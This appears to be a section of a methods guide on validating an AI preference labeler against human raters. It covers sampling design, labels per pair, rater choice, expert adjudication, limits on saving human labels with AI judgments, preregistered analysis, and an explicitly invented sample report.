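1. Write down what the true label means and how raters should handle ties.
2. Draw pairs at random from the data the AI labeler will label.
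3. Have at least three people label a shared set of pairs independently.
4. Have experts adjudicate a smaller random subset.
5. Choose the statistical model and the decision rule before looking at the AI labeler's score.
6. Report a range of estimates, with the assumption behind each.

### The definition and the data

Defining the true label comes first because the definition determines whom to hire. If the true label is a population's preference, the raters have to be a sample of that population. If it depends on a written standard, the developer also needs some expert labels to check the ordinary raters.

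The pairs that humans label should come from the data the AI labeler will label, because its accuracy, like human agreement, depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. If the labeler is 92% accurate on easy pairs and 65% accurate on hard ones, raising the share of hard pairs from 20% to 50% lowers its overall accuracy from about 87% to 78.5%. A better summarizer could cause such a shift by producing pairs of summaries that are closer in quality.

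Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study this problem for AI judges that decide whether an AI agent completed a task. They cite an earlier analysis in which three judges recognized 84–88% of the successes among the shortest attempts but only 18–48% among the longest. In their own simulation, they measured a judge's error rates once and used them to correct the success rates of four agents. The corrected rates never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs, and one agent's rate was off by 24.5 percentage points on average. When people checked a random sample of each agent's attempts, the bias stayed below 0.3 percentage points.

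Similar error rates in a calibration sample don't make it safe to reuse the calibration either. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the judge graded two models whose true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, and its measured quality didn't differ significantly between them. Using one calibration for both still produced an estimated gap of 8.9 points in the wrong direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. So a developer who changes the summarizer or the kind of post should draw a fresh calibration sample.

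### One label on 3,000 pairs or three labels on 1,000

Suppose the budget covers 3,000 human labels, raters are 80% accurate, the AI labeler is 90% accurate, and all errors are independent. The table gives 95% margins of error in percentage points when *p* and *q* are estimated from all the labels using the two-equation correction.

| Design | Margin for *c* | Margin for *p* | Margin for *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
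| 3,000 pairs, one label each | ±1.6 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 1,500 pairs, two labels each | ±1.7 | ±2.0 | ±2.8 |
| 1,000 pairs, three labels each | ±1.8 | ±1.7 | ±2.7 |
| 750 pairs, four labels each | ±1.9 | ±1.6 | ±2.8 |

The first design measures *c* best but can't estimate *a*. An agreement rate of 74% could then mean any *q* from 74% (if the raters are perfect) to 100% (if they are 74% accurate), even with independent errors. The other three designs are about equally precise. Three labels are better than two because they let the analyst estimate each rater's accuracy without using the AI labeler. The 50 to 100 pairs that Calderon and colleagues recommend for their replacement test are too few for this purpose, since 100 pairs with three labels each would leave a margin of about 8 points for *q*.

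Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that when the goal is to find the better of two classifiers, rather than to estimate their accuracy, one label per item beats a majority vote on fewer items if the budget is large enough. For example, if two AI labelers are 90% and 87% accurate and the raters are the same as before, the better labeler would score higher about 98% of the time with 3,000 single labels and about 95% of the time with 1,000 majority votes. Noise in the labels shrinks the measured gap between the labelers but doesn't usually reverse it. The result can fail if the raters' mistakes systematically favor the worse labeler, or if unlabeled pairs are expensive.

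An AI labeler can come out ahead of another with fewer human judgments than it takes to show that the lead isn't luck. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that comparing two models takes about 2.63 / δ² judgments, where δ is how far the win rate is from 50%. If the win rate in a pilot is 56%, that means about 731 judgments. When the rule is applied to the two AI labelers, counting only the pairs on which they disagree, it gives about 1,350 such pairs, or about 6,600 pairs including those on which they agree.

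A study of how opinion is divided needs more raters per pair. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) simulated evaluations based on datasets about topics such as toxicity and chatbot safety. About 1,000 labels in total were often enough, but the smallest workable design almost always had more than ten raters per item. When the model only has to match the majority, adding items helps more than adding raters, according to a summary of that work, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026).

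The three labels on each pair can come from different people for different pairs. If raters' accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average accuracy of three raters estimates the whole pool's average with a standard error of 2.9 points, however many pairs they label. With 30 raters, the standard error is 0.9 points. The dataset should record who gave each label, so that the analyst can allow for raters' habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that allowing for these habits increases the number of labels needed for a significant result. On one toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

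### Choosing the raters

An appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the score can depend on who the raters are. Highly educated, specially trained employees and a group hired from the general public compared pairs of chatbot responses, with ties allowed. AI labels, mostly from GPT-4, matched the trained group on 64% of 85 pairs and the general-public group on 44%.

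These rates shouldn't be read as typical, because the researchers chose the 85 pairs mainly from those on which the two groups disagreed. On the full set of 209 pairs, the groups gave the same label 70% of the time, or 77% without ties. Yan and colleagues compare this 70% with the AI's 64% and conclude that AI labels are less consistent with experts' labels than other people's labels. The selection makes that comparison unfair to the AI. When the two groups disagree on a pair, the outside group's label can't match the experts', so its match rate on the 85 pairs must have been far below 70%, and probably well below 64%.

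The 20-point difference between the groups is more informative because both rates come from the same pairs, but with only 85 pairs, it is barely larger than chance could explain. It suggests that where the groups differed, the AI labels were closer to the trained group's. A developer who wanted to follow the trained group's standard would have underrated these AI labels by hiring only outside raters. Someone who wanted to know what the public prefers would have overrated them by hiring only trained raters.

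A small pilot with both kinds of rater would show whether the choice between them matters for a given task. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating AI judges and found that few release labels from two identifiable groups on the same items, so developers will usually have to collect this data themselves.

### When adjudication is worth its cost

An adjudicated label comes from experts who examine a pair carefully and settle on an answer. Suppose it costs ten times as much as an ordinary label. A developer who has 1,000 pairs with three labels each could then buy 2,000 more ordinary labels for the price of 200 adjudicated ones, which would reduce the margin for *q* from 2.7 points to 2.1.

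Buying more ordinary labels is a poor use of the money if the raters' errors may not be independent of the AI labeler's. If raters are 80% accurate, the AI labeler is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent, the AI labeler and a given rater would both be wrong on 2% of pairs. If they are both wrong on 3.5%, the correction overestimates the AI labeler's accuracy, *q*, by 5 points, and more ordinary labels won't remove that error. The 200 adjudicated pairs give a less precise estimate, with a margin of about 4 points, but it doesn't depend on how the raters' errors are related to the AI labeler's.

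Adjudication is less useful when raters almost always agree on questions with definite answers, or when the developer would make the same decision at both ends of the plausible range. It makes no sense when the true label is a population's preference.

The experts can also reach agreement by giving in. Suppose three experts are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes. A majority vote of their separate labels is right about 90% of the time. If two always defer to the most senior during discussion, all three will agree on every pair but be right on only 80% of them. The SummEval experts agreed more after seeing one another's scores, and OpenAI's researchers reached 95% agreement after discussion. Neither result can show whether people corrected mistakes or conformed.

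Each expert should record a label and a reason before the discussion starts, and nobody should know which label came from the AI. The developer can include some pairs with a planted factual error and check whether discussion moves the experts toward the right answer. A second panel can judge some of the same pairs without contact with the first. If the two panels agree on 82% of them and err independently, each is about 90% accurate, by the same formula as for two raters.

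### How many expert labels cheaper ones can save

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often combine a few of them with many AI judgments, using methods such as prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of combining the two kinds of label can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many AI judgments are available.

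The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited AI judgments, *n* true labels are worth at most

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

and ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's rate of agreement with the true verdicts is no higher than the model's success rate. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The judge will mark 18% of the answers wrong, and half of those will actually be correct. ρ² is then 0.39, so the developer would still need 610 true labels to do the work of 1,000.

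High agreement between the judge and the true verdicts doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of this model's answers are correct, a judge that approved a random 90% of them would agree with the true verdicts 82% of the time and estimate the right success rate, but its verdicts would carry no information about which answers were correct.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. Using a judge could have saved more than half of the true labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. The saving can also be larger when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from half of the true labels to three quarters.

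The proof applies to any cheap source of labels, including crowd workers. When a developer validates an AI labeler, the labeler is the model being evaluated and ordinary raters supply the cheap labels. If raters are 80% accurate, the AI labeler is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, adding unlimited rater labels to 200 adjudicated pairs would make the estimate only as precise as one from about 240 adjudicated pairs alone. Using majority votes of three raters instead would raise that equivalent to about 320 pairs.

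For a planned study, Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for how many human labels to collect. If a study would need *n*\* human labels on their own, and an AI judge labels *N* items, then

human labels needed = *N*(1 − ρ²) / (*N* / *n*\* − ρ²)

Kim's example requires 65 human ratings to reach a target of 200, given a ρ² of 0.70 and 2,000 AI ratings. Preference labels rarely predict each other that well. If an AI labeler matches people on 78% of pairs and both labels are equally common, ρ is 0.56 and ρ² is 0.31. The same target would then require at least 138 human labels, even with unlimited AI labels. Kim treats the human ratings as the gold standard, so the formula doesn't account for their errors.

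### Which pairs to send to experts

A random subset is best for estimating accuracy, but a developer who also wants to correct bad labels might send experts the pairs on which they can help most. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, points out that an AI judge can be uncertain either because it cannot predict how people would label an item or because it correctly predicts that people are divided. More labels help only in the first case.

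Lail's method estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using labels already collected to learn how far to trust the judge. The test used 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 human labels. When experts could label a tenth of the items, choosing them by the judge's estimated lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels did almost as well.

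The judge's stated confidence was a poor indicator of its accuracy. When it predicted the rolls of loaded dice, its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 with no information about the dice but was only 15 with detailed descriptions, even though its predictions were then almost perfect.

Targeting particular pairs for human labeling helps less when the goal is to estimate an average. In Kim's examples, sampling more heavily where the AI predicts people poorly saved at most 12.9% of the human labels. Ameur and colleagues found that simple random sampling had only about 8% more variance than the best possible allocation. If a developer targets some pairs, every pair still needs a known chance of selection so the analyst can weight the results.

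### Fixing the analysis in advance

Developers should fix the tie rule and statistical model in advance, as with the definition, so that nobody can pick the most favorable result. They should also choose the prompt using separate pairs from those used to report its accuracy. If they tested 11 equally good prompts on 1,000 pairs with one label each, and the scores varied independently, the best-scoring prompt would look about 2 points better than it really was.

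Evaluators should also decide when to stop collecting labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated an analyst who recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every one of 3,000 observations. The interval contained the true value at every check in only about 54% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of runs, but they were wider.

### A sample report

Fiedler recommends that authors state which sources of error their confidence intervals cover, and that they weaken their claims when the diagnostics look bad. The invented report below follows that advice. In the underlying data, the AI labeler matched all three raters on 568 pairs, two raters on 268, one on 105 and none on 59.

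One estimate in the report allows for hard pairs by assuming that everyone guesses on some share of pairs and has a constant accuracy on the rest. This model has three unknowns and the four counts contain only three independent quantities, so it fits them exactly and the data can't be used to check it. The developer chose the adjudicated accuracy as the main estimate in advance. The intervals account for uncertainty from sampling pairs, but not from the choice of raters or mistakes by the adjudicators.

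| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| True label | The summary that better meets the written standard |
| Pair selection | 1,120 pairs, drawn at random from the 200,000 that the AI labeler will label |
| Raters | Three per pair, from a pool of 30 trained raters working independently |
| Tie rule | Leave out the 120 pairs on which any rater marked a tie; all figures below cover the other 1,000 |
| Human-human agreement (*a*) | 75.1% |
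| AI-human agreement (*c*) | 78.2% with a single rater, which is 3.0 ± 1.8 points above *a* |
| Agreement ceiling | Between 78% (the AI labeler's own score) and 85% |
| *q*, two-equation correction | 90% ± 2 |
| *q*, Dawid-Skene with equally accurate raters | 90%, but the fit is poor: 105 pairs split 2–2, and the model predicts 85 |
| *q*, allowing for hard pairs | 86% ± 3, with everyone guessing on 18% of pairs |
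| *q*, adjudicated subset (main estimate) | 85% ± 5, or 170 of 200 randomly chosen pairs |
| *p*, adjudicated subset | 81.5%, or 489 of 600 labels |
| Range for *q* without independence | 60–97%, from *c* and the adjudicated *p* alone |
| Decision rule, set in advance | Use the AI labels if the AI labeler is at most 5 points less accurate than an average rater, allowing for sampling error |
| Decision | Use the AI labels in place of single-rater labels for this summarizer, because the AI labeler was 3.5 ± 5 points more accurate; keep experts for disputed facts, and repeat the validation when the summarizer changes |
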